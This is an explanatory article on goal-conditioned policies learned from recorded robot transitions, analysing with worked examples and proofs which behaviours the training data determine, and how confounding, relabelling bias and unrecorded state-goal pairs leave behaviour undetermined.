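# Goal-Conditioned Policies Trained on Recorded Transitions: What the Data Determine and What They Leave Open

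## What is a goal-conditioned policy, and how is it trained on recorded transitions?

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions. It takes a system's current state and a desired state, and returns a probability for each available action. For example, the two states might be given as photographs of a rope, one showing it on a table and the other showing it bent into an S, and each action might consist of a place to grip the rope and a place to let go. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence, and most examples come from robotics.

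One way to obtain such a policy without a reward function or expert demonstrations is supervised learning on records of past behaviour. A robot acts for a while, and a log records each state, the action taken there and the next state. The action led to that next state whatever its original purpose, so the trainer treats the next state as the goal and fits a model that predicts the action from the state and this goal. The log contains only some combinations of state and goal, but people may ask for any combination in deployment. This raises the question of how much of the policy's behaviour the log determines. That question is separate from the usual concerns about the amount of data and the quality of the model, because it remains even with an endless log and a perfect fit.

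### Definitions and a small example

A *state* s describes everything about a situation that affects what happens next, and an *action* a is one of the choices available in that state. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If this probability is always 0 or 1, the transitions are deterministic. A *trajectory* is a sequence of alternating states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), and a *recorded transition* is one step of it, the triple (s, a, s′).

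The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the record. It may be a random number generator, a person at a joystick, an earlier version of the policy in training, or several of these at different times. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat the record as coming from a mixture of policies, one for each trajectory, and assume that it does not include which policy produced which trajectory.

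The goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Here g is a complete state. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) also defines goals this way, which avoids having to decide which features of a state matter. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser definition that allows a goal such as "reach this x-coordinate", which many different states satisfy. The *commanded goal* is the one the policy receives in deployment, as opposed to the goals in its training data.

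A world of six states, A to F, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The actions are left and right, the moves are deterministic, and the record holds three trips with five transitions between them:

| Trip | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | right | B |
| 1 | B | right | C |
| 2 | D | right | B |
| 2 | B | left | E |
| 3 | A | left | F |

Suppose the process behind this record produces only the three trips, each a third of the time. A longer record would then add only more copies of the same five transitions.

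### The training loss

*Next-state training* looks for the policy that minimises

L(π) = −E[ log π(a | s, g = s′) ],

where E is the average over recorded transitions (s, a, s′). For each transition the policy receives the state and the next state, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded action. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. On the top row of the table the inputs are A and B, and the loss falls as the policy puts more probability on "right". If the average runs over the true data distribution instead of a finite log, L is the *population loss*.

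An *inverse dynamics model* infers the action from a state and the next state, so a policy trained with the next state as its goal is an inverse dynamics model. *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (Pathak, Mahmoudieh et al., 2018) presents the one-step case in this form and then extends it to goals several steps away.

The loss compares the policy's output only with the recorded action, so it penalizes the policy for preferring a different action even if that action would have led to the same next state. Pathak and colleagues mention a robot stuck against a corner, where turning and driving forward have the same effect, so the log may pair identical inputs with either action. They added a loss term based on where a learned model predicts the chosen action will lead. With that term, their robot's success rate at tying a knot in a rope rose from 36% to 60%.

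*Later-state relabelling* uses the same loss but lets any later state of the same trajectory serve as the goal. A trajectory therefore yields examples of the form (state at time t, action at time t, state at time t + h) for every h of at least 1. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this scheme. A trajectory through 50 states gives 49 examples under next-state training and 1,225 under later-state relabelling. In the six-state record, relabelling adds two examples: "right" at A with goal C, and "right" at D with goal E.

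When an action led to the next state in one step, there is little doubt that it was a good way to reach that state. The extra examples are less clear. If the goal is a state forty steps later, the action may not have been a sensible move towards it, since the trajectory may have wandered in between. Ghosh and colleagues deal with this by also giving the policy the number of remaining steps, h, and by defining success as being at the goal when those steps run out. A detour that takes exactly h steps is then as good as any other route. In Ghugare and colleagues' version, the policy's only inputs are the state and the goal, which is drawn at random from the later states of the trajectory.

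Both schemes discard the goal that the behaviour policy was pursuing, if it had one. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central limitation of the approach. If a robot sets out for one site and ends up at another, relabelling turns its trajectory into a successful demonstration of reaching the second site. Training doesn't use the evidence that its actions were bad for reaching the first. Their method adds a second loss term that penalises actions when the trajectory ended far from the original goal, with a learned measure of what counts as far.

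### Where the idea came from and where it is in use

Inverse dynamics models are older than deep learning; Pathak and colleagues cite work by Jordan and Rumelhart from 1992. Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) presented an influential version with neural networks and camera images in *Learning to Poke by Poking*. Their robot spent more than 400 hours poking 16 objects at random, over 100,000 times, and photographed the table before and after each poke. The model learned to predict from the two photographs where, at what angle and how far the robot had poked. In the tests, the goal photograph often showed an object much further away than one poke could push it, so the robot would poke, take a new photograph, pair it with the same goal and poke again, up to ten times. This worked for a bottle from the training set and for a cup the robot had never touched, but it failed when another object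 stood in the way.

The rope example in the opening comes from *Combining Self-Supervised Learning and Imitation for Vision-Based Rope Manipulation* (Nair, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which used about 60,000 before-and-after pairs that the robot collected on its own. At first the robot moved the rope at random. The researchers then fitted a model to 30,000 of these random moves and used it to choose further moves, aimed at photographs of rope shapes that people had arranged by hand. They divided the action into 400 grip locations, 36 directions and 10 lengths, giving 144,000 possible actions, so that the network could output probabilities over actions, as the definition requires. In deployment, a person arranged a rope step by step into a letter or a knot, and photographs of those steps served as the commanded goals, one after another. The policy was therefore commanded to reach shapes made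 by a person after training on shapes the robot had produced.

Relabelling uses a transition seen on the way to one goal as training data for another. Ghosh and colleagues credit Kaelbling with first showing that this is possible. Her 1993 paper, *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for learning to reach goals that keep changing. Andrychowicz and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning and called it hindsight. For example, a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net has still learned how to score in a net further to the right. In a toy task where the agent flips bits one at a time until they match a target string, a standard algorithm solved strings of at most 13 bits without relabelled goals and 50 bits with them.

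Hindsight experience replay still computes rewards and learns a value function, which estimates future reward. Ghosh and colleagues dropped both, kept only the supervised loss, and called the method goal-conditioned supervised learning. Their algorithm commands some goals, records what happens, relabels the data, fits the policy, and repeats with the new policy collecting the data. They also prove a guarantee for training on a fixed record without this loop, but it assumes that moves are deterministic and that the behaviour policy has full support, meaning it tries every action. The six-state record does not meet the full-support condition because it contains no move left from D.

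Training on fixed records has since become a field with its own benchmarks. *OGBench*, by Park and colleagues, has 85 datasets in 8 types of environment, from mazes to puzzles for a robot arm, and 6 reference algorithms. For each type of task, they aimed to include at least one task on which the best existing method succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time.

The more visible use in 2026 is in robots that predict a future and then work out how to bring it about. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, call the most direct design "imagine-then-execute". A video model generates pictures of how the task should unfold, and an inverse dynamics model or goal-conditioned policy turns those pictures into motor commands. This design is attractive because the video model can learn from ordinary footage, which is plentiful, and only the second component needs logs that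 include actions. In *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026), each type of robot has its own inverse dynamics model, which takes the motion of pixels between predicted frames as input. The robot executes a short run of actions, and then the video model makes a new prediction.

In such a system, the commanded goal is a generated image. *EVA* (2026) reports a case in which visual glitches in a generated video coincided with erratic commands, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it. A clean image of a state that the robot has no recorded way of reaching from its current state would be harder to spot than a glitch.

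### Support, shift and missing information

The *support* of the data is the set of inputs that the data-generating process produces with positive probability. For next-state training on the six-state record, the support is five state-goal pairs: A with B, A with F, B with C, B with E, and D with B. Later-state relabelling adds A with C and D with E. Every other pair is *off-support*, and collecting more data from the same process would not produce it.

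Off-support is a stronger condition than rare. A pair that turns up once in a million transitions is in the support, and a long enough log will include it. In the rope experiments, the robot drew the length of each random move from a range of 1 to 15 centimetres, so no log of such moves, however long, would include a 30-centimetre move. A policy can still succeed on off-support pairs. The poking robot of Agrawal and colleagues pushed objects to places far beyond the reach of any recorded poke. Something besides the recorded pairs has to account for that success, but it did not get the robot around an obstacle.

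*Covariate shift* is a change in how often inputs occur between training and deployment, while the correct output for each input stays the same. At B, the recorded next state is C half the time and E half the time. If users ask for E nine times in ten, the inputs have shifted, but "left" is still the right answer for E, and a policy that has learned both pairs perfectly still makes no errors on them. The shift does harm when the fit is imperfect, because errors on an input that was rare in training become frequent. If users ask for a pair outside the support, the log contains no answer for the policy to learn.

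A behaviour is *identified* if the data distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, given unlimited data and perfect fitting. For example, the equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, however many times it is repeated. Similarly, if two policies both reach the lowest possible population loss but act differently on some input, the data do not identify the behaviour on that input.

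This kind of gap is easy to confuse with ordinary learning error. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the usual division into estimation, approximation and optimisation error. Estimation error arises because a finite sample only roughly resembles the distribution behind it. Approximation error arises when the family of models does not contain the right function, and optimisation error when training fails to find the best member of the family. More data of the same kind shrinks the estimation error, and a larger network or a better optimiser can shrink the other two.

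None of that supplies missing information. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, removes all three errors by assuming the true data distribution, a model family that contains the right answer and exact optimisation. Even then, demonstrations do not identify the effects of actions outside their support. The same assumptions are useful for state-goal pairs because, with an endless log and a perfect fit, only a lack of information can leave the policy undetermined.

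When the six-state policy starts at A with E as its goal, it can get there by going right to B and then left to E. The log contains both moves, each a third of the time, but no recorded trip makes them in succession. Ghugare and colleagues use a similar example with five states, in which two policies collect the data and neither travels from state 2 to state 4, although the recorded moves connect the two states. At A, the policy must choose between two actions, one of which leads to F, where the record stops.

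## What does training determine where there is data?

For each state and goal that appear together in the training data, a policy with the lowest possible loss must choose each action exactly as often as it occurs in the examples with that state and goal. Whether those frequencies are a good way to reach the goal depends on who collected the data and how random the transitions are.

### What the lowest loss requires

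Let ρ(s, g) be the probability that a training example drawn at random has state s and goal g. Let p(a | s, g) be the share of those examples in which the recorded action is a. The population loss is then

L(π) = −Σ_{s,g} ρ(s, g) Σ_a p(a | s, g) log π(a | s, g).

Now replace log π with log p − log(p/π), which is the same quantity. The loss splits into two parts:

L(π) = C + Σ_{s,g} ρ(s, g) D(s, g), where D(s, g) = Σ_a p(a | s, g) log [ p(a | s, g) / π(a | s, g) ].

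The constant C depends only on ρ and p, so changing the policy does not affect it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the policy matches the recorded frequencies for that pair and positive otherwise. The loss therefore reaches its minimum, C, when π(a | s, g) = p(a | s, g) for every pair with positive probability. Yu uses the same split to find the optimum of behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation without next states as goals.

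In the six-state record, C is zero because each state-goal pair occurs with only one action. If a pair occurs with one action a quarter of the time and another the rest of the time, even a perfect policy has a loss of 0.56 on it, so a policy may fit the data perfectly even if its training loss stops falling at a high value. The weights ρ also matter in practice. On that same pair, a policy that gives each action half the probability has a divergence of 0.13. If the pair makes up one example in a thousand, this error adds only 0.00013 to the loss, and an imperfect optimiser may leave it uncorrected. Pairs with ρ = 0 add nothing to the sum.

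### Effectiveness multiplied by habit

Under next-state training, p(a | s, g) has a more informative form. Write μ(a | s) for the behaviour policy and T(g | s, a) for the transition probability. A random recorded transition starts in s with some probability d(s), continues with action a with probability μ(a | s), and ends in g with probability T(g | s, a). Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole triple. Dividing by the same product summed over all actions b gives the share that belongs to a:

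p(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) T(g | s, a) / Σ_b μ(b | s) T(g | s, b).

The factor d(s) cancels, so the target does not depend on how often the record visits s, provided it visits s at all. The formula is Bayes' rule, with μ as the prior. Given that the behaviour policy was in s and then arrived in g, it gives the posterior distribution over the action taken in between.

A person trying to reach g would look only at T, the effectiveness of each action. The formula multiplies T by μ, so an action that the behaviour policy rarely took gets a low probability even if it works very well. Suppose there are two actions:

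| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded actions in s | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of reaching g | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of recorded arrivals at g | 25% | 75% |

In 1,000 recorded visits to s, the behaviour policy takes action 1 on 100 visits and reaches g on 90 of them. It takes action 2 on the other 900 and reaches g on 270. Of the 360 arrivals, 90 followed action 1, so the perfectly trained policy picks action 1 only 25% of the time. It succeeds 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45% of the time, while always picking action 1 would succeed 90% of the time. Taking the policy's most probable action, action 2, instead of sampling lowers the success rate to 30%, below the behaviour policy's 36%. Training on data from uniformly random actions would raise the success rate to 75%, but the policy would still pick the worse action a quarter of the time.

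The problem is smaller when transitions are less random. If they are deterministic, T is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives zero probability to every action that does not lead to g. The remaining actions all lead to g and keep their recorded proportions. The robot stuck against a corner would turn or drive forward about as often as in its log, and either action works when the goal is the next state.

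When transitions are random, sampling from the posterior never does worse than the behaviour policy. Let m be the behaviour policy's average success rate at reaching g from s, and let v be the variance of the success rates across its actions. The trained policy's success rate is Σ_a μ(a | s) T(g | s, a)² / m, which equals m + v/m. In the example, this is 0.36 + 0.0324/0.36 = 0.45. The gain is zero if all the recorded actions work equally well, and it grows as they differ more. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that one round of training gives this kind of improvement, including for goals many steps away. For those goals, a discounted probability of being at the goal later replaces T.

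The same data contain enough information to choose better. Dividing the trained policy by the behaviour policy gives a ratio proportional to T. This ratio is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for action 1 and 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 for action 2. The true success rates are in the same three-to-one proportion, so the action with the highest ratio is the best one. Yu similarly points out that, in a system that predicts a future and then infers an action, the two parts jointly determine T for every action in the support, if no hidden variable interferes. Such systems ordinarily don't use this information.

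Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy by training a second network on the same actions without the goal input, then use the ratio to choose actions. The median improvement on the standard tasks from Ghosh and colleagues was only 3%. The appendix to *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* describes a harsher test on a fixed record. The researchers took a trained policy and replaced its preferred action with a random other one 95% of the time, so that good actions were rare in the data. The median improvement in this test was 149%. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to be cautious about good benchmark results for plain relabelling. The correction has a weakness with finite data, because a small error in the estimated frequency of a rare action causes a large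 error in the ratio.

*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) uses the formula differently. It pairs a planner that generates a sequence of future states with an inverse dynamics model, keeping the part of the posterior that comes from T but replacing μ with a policy trained to prefer actions with high estimated future reward. To get μ from the same network, it leaves out the next state in a fraction of the training examples. Replacing μ improved the planner's average return on a standard set of locomotion and maze tasks, and on the mazes the combination beat both the planner alone and the reward-trained policy alone.

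All these corrections work only with actions that occur in the data. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) states that its posterior covers only actions in the behaviour policy's support and need not be the best policy the environment allows. For an action the behaviour policy never took, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

### When the behaviour policy was already pursuing goals

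The guarantee of improvement is relative to μ, the average behaviour in a state. That is the right baseline if the data come from a robot acting at random. But if they come from a skilled operator who pursued different goals at different times, μ averages the operator's behaviour over all those goals, and the operator may have been much better at each goal than this average is.

For example, suppose action x leads to goal X 90% of the time and to goal Y 10% of the time, and action y does the reverse. A skilled operator always picks the matching action and succeeds 90% of the time. If the operator pursues both goals equally often, 10% of the recorded arrivals at X are accidents that followed action y. The trained policy copies these accidents, so when given goal X it picks y 10% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. If the operator instead pursues X nine times as often as Y, half of the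 recorded arrivals at Y are failed attempts at X. When given goal Y, the policy then picks x half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with the operator's 90%.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe training on relabelled data as two steps, first averaging the policies for the different goals and then reweighting the average by how well each action serves the commanded goal. The averaging can worsen performance more than the reweighting improves it. In their one-state example with two goals, the trained policies were about 13% worse than the policies that collected the data. In a small navigation world where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, repeated rounds of relabelling gave near-optimal behaviour only for the common goal.

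The averaging does no harm if the operator passes through different states for different goals, because there is nothing to average. It does the most harm where goals call for different actions in the same states. A larger network or a longer log doesn't help, because the problem is in the distribution the network is trained to fit. The full correction of Eysenbach and colleagues multiplies the ratio by the policy that collected data for the given goal, so it needs a record of the original goals, which relabelling discards.

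### Commanding the futures that the record already contains

If the commanded goals occur exactly as often as the corresponding next states in the record, the trained policy takes each action exactly as often as the behaviour policy did.

The proof is short. Write T_μ(g | s) = Σ_b μ(b | s) T(g | s, b) for the probability that the behaviour policy goes from s to g. This is the denominator of the posterior. If the commanded goals follow T_μ, the overall probability of action a in state s is

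Σ_g T_μ(g | s) p(a | s, g) = Σ_g μ(a | s) T(g | s, a) = μ(a | s).

The denominator cancels in the first step. In the second, the probabilities T(g | s, a) sum to 1 because action a always leads to some next state. In the two-action example, suppose the only other next state is one the behaviour policy reaches 64% of the time, and action 1 accounts for 1 in 64 of those arrivals. Averaging over both goals gives 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 1/64 = 0.10, the original share of action 1.

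Yu applies this identity to robots that predict a future and then infer the action. Suppose the future predictor and the inverse dynamics model both learn from the same demonstrations and fit them perfectly. If the robot samples futures in the proportions it learned, its actions have the same probabilities as those of a policy that imitates the demonstrator directly. If the demonstrator also used no information that the robot lacks, the robot and the demonstrator have the same distribution over whole trajectories, because equal action probabilities in the first state give equal chances of each second state, and so on. The result also holds with language instructions if the demonstrations included them, and the robot then imitates what the demonstrator did under the given instruction.

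This rules out one possible explanation for the success of such robots. Others remain, such as the video model's extra footage, or the possibility that predicting images helps a network learn useful features from limited data. How the system picks a future also matters. In Yu's example, one future occurs 60% of the time and another 40%, each with its own action. Sampling preserves those proportions, but a system that always picks the most likely future always takes the first action.

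Goal-conditioning changes how often the policy takes each action in a state only if the commanded goals come in different proportions from the recorded ones. The commands are still useful when the proportions match. At B in the six-state world, a user who asks for C half the time and E half the time gets the requested state every time, although the frequencies of left and right are the same as in the record. A user who always asks for E gets "left" every time, which does change the frequencies. Deployment is usually closer to this second case, because people command goals to get particular outcomes.

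### Hidden influences on the recorded actions

So far T has stood for both how often g followed a in the record and how often g would follow if the policy chose a. These can differ if the behaviour policy used information that the record leaves out, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Training can completely determine a policy's actions even when the log does not determine how often they succeed, as Yu's example shows. A demonstrator sees a hidden coin toss Z and picks action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world, the outcome equals the action. In the other, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the action has no effect. Both worlds produce the same log, in which action 1 always precedes outcome 1, so training gives the same policy for both. Given outcome 1 as the goal, the policy takes action 1, which succeeds every time in the first world and half the time in the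 second.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on causal models for robot manipulation, sets out when the two meanings of T agree. The main condition is that nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the action and the outcome. This can hold even with an incomplete view of the world. If neither the robot nor the person guiding it could tell how slippery a table was, the record still gives the right average effect of a push. The condition fails if the person could tell and adjusted the pushes accordingly. The random pokes of Agrawal and colleagues' robot meet the condition, but data from a person at a joystick with a better view than the robot's camera may not.

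The effect can be large in goal-reaching tasks. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a maze with a shortcut across three swamp cells. Each cell is active with probability 0.3 at every step, and entering an active cell freezes the agent for the rest of the episode. The demonstrator could see which cells were active and waited when necessary, so its trips along the shortcut succeeded. Fewer demonstrations took a safe detour. The learner could not see the swamp. Behaviour cloning with later-state relabelling always took the shortcut and succeeded 34.7% of the time, close to the 0.7³ = 34.3% chance that all three cells are inactive.

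Huang and colleagues also work out how much such a log still determines. If the demonstrator steps forward 70% of the time and always gets across, stepping forward is safe in those cases. The log contains no evidence about what stepping forward would have done in the other 30%, when the demonstrator waited, so the true chance of safety could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Their method assumes bad outcomes in the unknown cases, guided by extra recordings of states that unskilled behaviour reached. It took the detour and succeeded every time. This pessimism was right for the swamp, but it is an assumption. In another of their tasks, the safe route takes about 39 steps instead of 13, and a learner that assumes the worst would take the longer route even if the short one were safe.

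A missing variable causes further problems if its distribution changes. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) consider expert data that omit some context the expert could see. They prove that if this context affects what counts as success but not how the environment changes, two experts can produce identical-looking records even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. An expert's unrecorded goal is a context of this kind. Relabelling avoids guessing the goal by using the outcome instead, but it introduces the averaging described above.

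A policy that receives its own past actions as input can also treat those actions as evidence about the hidden variable, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls a delusion. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who buys only when a private source indicates that the price will rise. A model trained on the trader's records correctly predicts a profit after each of the trader's purchases. When the model generates its own purchase, it still predicts a profit, even though that purchase was a guess.

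### Who takes the next steps

With later-state relabelling, a goal may be many steps ahead. The posterior has the same form, but it uses the probability that a recorded trajectory reaches g at some point after action a in state s, instead of T(g | s, a). That probability depends on all the actions in between, which the behaviour policy chose in the recorded data but the trained policy chooses in deployment.

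Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, express the difference as two questions. The first is which action would lead to the goal if the old behaviour policy made all later choices, and the second is which action would lead there if the new policy made them. Training provides the answer to the first, but a user needs the answer to the second. Douglas and colleagues named this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*.

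Karwowski and Douglas use a mountain race as an example. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path forks once more. On the ridge, one branch leads to the finish in time and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish more slowly, and the runner is in time with probability 3/4. If the recorded runners chose at random, half of those on the ridge and three quarters of those in the forest finished in time. A policy trained on these runs and asked to succeed therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. At the fork on the ridge, it always takes the branch to the finish, because every successful runner there did. The policy would always succeed on the ridge, but it takes the forest 60% of the time because half the recorded runners on the ridge took the wrong branch. Its overall success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, compared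 with 62.5% for the random runners and 100% for a policy that always takes the ridge and then the correct branch.

The bias is against plans that need several good choices in a row, and it grows with the number of choices needed. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which playing three diamonds in a row always wins, while opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. After training on random players, the policy opens with a diamond a third of the time. If the game required ten diamonds, a random player who opened with one would complete the run once in 512 attempts. The policy would then open with a diamond once in 257 games, although in those games it would play every later card correctly.

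More data of the same kind do not remove the bias. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. Going first against a random opponent, it scored 0.57 on average when given no goal (a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5) and 0.71 when given the goal of winning. Further training on its own games raised this to 0.83. A small network also makes ordinary errors, so incoherence may not account for the whole gap.

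In the race and the card game, the safe option succeeds or fails by chance. If moves are deterministic and the goal is a definite state, incoherence can still make the policy take a roundabout route, but the policy still arrives. Suppose some recorded trajectory passes through a state s and later reaches a goal g. Any action that the perfectly trained policy might take at s when aiming for g was part of a recorded route from s to g. Because moves are deterministic, the action leads to the same next state as in the record, and some recorded trajectory continued from that state to g. The same holds at every step, so the policy never leaves the support on its way to g. If it also receives the number of remaining steps, as in Ghosh and colleagues' version, it arrives exactly on time. Without that input it may wander, but it eventually arrives if there are finitely many states.

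This argument fails when transitions are random, because an action that once led towards g may now lead to a state from which no recorded trajectory reached g. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study policies that receive both a goal and a number of remaining steps, in worlds with finitely many states. They prove that training still produces a close-to-optimal policy when the transitions are close enough to deterministic. Away from the deterministic case, they found examples in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the trained policy's success rate jump.

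## Which behaviours does training leave undetermined?

If a state-goal pair has probability zero in the training data, every way of acting on that pair gives the same population loss. The policy still returns an action when a user commands that goal in that state, but the data do not determine that action.

### Why the loss cannot decide

Grouped by state-goal pair, the population loss is

L(π) = Σ_{s,g} ρ(s, g) ℓ(s, g; π).

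Here ρ(s, g) is again the pair's probability in training, and ℓ(s, g; π) is the average loss on its examples. Let π₂ be a policy obtained from any policy π₁ by changing the action probabilities only on some pairs with ρ = 0. The changed pairs add nothing to either policy's loss, because no training example contains them. The two policies are identical on every other pair, so L(π₁) = L(π₂). If π₁ has the lowest possible loss, so does π₂.

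The six-state world has 30 ordered pairs of distinct states. Next-state training fixes the policy on 5 of them and leaves 25 open, while later-state relabelling fixes 7 and leaves 23 open. Each open pair has two possible actions. Among policies that always choose the same action for a given pair, 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 fit the record perfectly under next-state training and 2²³ = 8,388,608 do under relabelling. At A with goal E, half of these policies go right towards B, and the other half, which fit the record equally well, go left to F.

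More data from the same process would not supply the missing pairs. A larger network can represent every policy that a smaller one can, so it has at least as many ways to reach the lowest loss. A better optimiser finds one of the tied policies more reliably, but the loss does not determine which one. A penalty on large network weights can break the tie, but the result would be the same if E lay to the left of A.

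Ghugare and colleagues trained goal-conditioned policies on maze data in which each behaviour policy stayed within its own region, then gave them goals in other regions. Training a transformer policy on 10 million transitions, ten times the original amount, barely improved its success rate, and adding layers had no effect.

Larger networks sometimes act better on new combinations of familiar starts and goals. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry boxes across a grid. One task tested such combinations by always placing the training goals in a quarter of the grid next to the starting quarter, and the test goals in the diagonally opposite one. Across their tests, enlarging the network that estimates future reward improved success considerably, and by more than switching between the two families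 of learning algorithm they compared. These agents collected their own data as they learned, so the result may not carry over to supervised training on a fixed record.

It also doesn't contradict the proof, which shows that the loss doesn't determine which of the tied policies is learned. That depends on *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning method favour one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Changing the network size can change this bias, and doing so helped in the box task but made no difference in the mazes.

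### Continuous states and goals

If states and goals vary continuously, as joint angles do, training determines the policy except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. The result above has to be restated this way because any exact pair may have probability zero, so applying it to each pair separately would seem to leave the whole policy undetermined.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that a conditional probability such as p(a | s, g) is not uniquely determined on regions of inputs that have probability zero. A conditional probability only has to give the right totals over regions of inputs. Replacing its values on a region of probability zero with any constant between 0 and 1 leaves all the totals the same, so the altered function is as valid as the original.

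Much of this freedom disappears if the policy must be continuous, meaning that its action probabilities never jump as the inputs change. For continuous inputs, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If two continuous policies differ at a point of the support, they also differ throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. This neighbourhood has positive probability, so at least one of the policies fails to match the recorded frequencies there, and its loss is above the minimum. Two continuous policies that both have the lowest loss must therefore agree on the whole support.

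The rope robot's random moves were 1 to 15 centimetres long. Its log may not contain a move of exactly 7.3 centimetres, but a long log contains many slightly shorter and slightly longer ones, and continuity determines the policy's output for the length in between. The log has no moves close to 30 centimetres, so continuity allows any output there, provided the output doesn't jump between 15 and 30 centimetres. Narrowing the possibilities requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which is a stronger assumption than continuity.

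### Five kinds of gap

Next-state training leaves most pairs open, even if the record contains every action in every state. If moves are deterministic, a state with k actions has at most k possible next states, so in a world of n states this training can fix at most nk of the n(n − 1) pairs. In the six-state world, which has two actions, the limit is 12 of 30. The box world of Bortkiewicz and colleagues has six actions and, with eight boxes on a five-by-five grid, more than a million arrangements, so next-state training could fix at most about six pairs in a million. Later-state relabelling covers more because it pairs each state with every later state in the trajectory.

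The open pairs in the six-state world divide as follows:

| Why the pair is open | Example | Open after next-state training | Open after later-state relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record has no action in the state | F with goal B | 15 | 15 |
| The state has recorded actions, but the goal never follows any action | B with goal A | 4 | 4 |
| The record has actions in the state and arrivals at the goal, but never together | A with goal E | 6 | 4 |
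| Total | | 25 | 23 |

Training does not determine what the policy does in a state where the record has no action. The trips end at C, E and F, so the record has no action there, just as it has none in states the robot never reached. The same applies when a state is new because of its context, such as a new kind of patient for a care robot. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that the expert's policy is not identifiable in a context that the expert data never covered, and they assume full coverage in the rest of their analysis.

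Training does not determine how the policy acts when given a goal that no recorded trip reaches. The trips start at A and D and never return there, so a user at B who commands A gets an arbitrary action, even if the world has an easy way back. A robot that has only taken objects off a shelf has the same problem when someone asks it to put one back. The full shelf appears many times in its data, but only as a starting point.

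*A state and a goal recorded separately.* This gap is easy to miss because the state and the goal each appear in the data. Ghugare and colleagues trace it to the mixture of behaviour policies. Suppose a single policy replaced the mixture and chose actions in each state in their recorded proportions, regardless of the trip. In the six-state world, it would go left or right with equal probability at A, and again at B. Over many trips it would visit each state as often as the recorded trips do, but it would travel from A through B to E on one trip in six, which the recorded trips never do. Counting visits to states cannot reveal this difference, so a check has to look at pairs of states and goals. Ghugare and colleagues checked a standard collection of maze data intended to test whether a policy can reach a goal from a state when the two were never recorded together. They found that the data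 already contained most of the test pairs, so they had to collect new data.

The record contains five of the twelve combinations of state and action, and going left at D is one of the missing ones. A missing action can matter even for a state and goal where training determines what the policy does. At D with goal E, later-state relabelling trains the policy to go right, the only action recorded there, which reaches E in two steps. Going left might reach E in one step, or it might wreck the robot, so we can't tell from the record whether a better action was available.

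Training leaves the policy's behaviour undetermined when the commanded next state is one that no action can produce. From A, for example, a single step leads only to B or F. If a planner commands C as the very next state, no behaviour policy could have supplied an example, even one that tried every action in every state. In the Bayes formula for the trained policy, every T(g | s, a) is zero, so the result is zero divided by zero. The policy will still return an action, which may happen to be "right", the one that at least leads towards C. But if the planner's next command assumes that the robot has already reached C, the planner will still be wrong about where the robot is.

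These categories overlap. After next-state training, the input pairing state A with goal C belongs to the table's category for states and goals recorded separately, but it is also an impossible command, because C cannot be the next state after A. A user who only wants to reach C eventually is making a reasonable request, but the policy receives the same input in both cases.

### Two worlds with the same record

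At A with goal E, the record contains the moves the policy needs, but next-state training does not combine them. Ghugare and colleagues point out that other algorithms can extract this kind of information from the same data. However, no algorithm can determine the outcome of an action that nobody tried without a further assumption.

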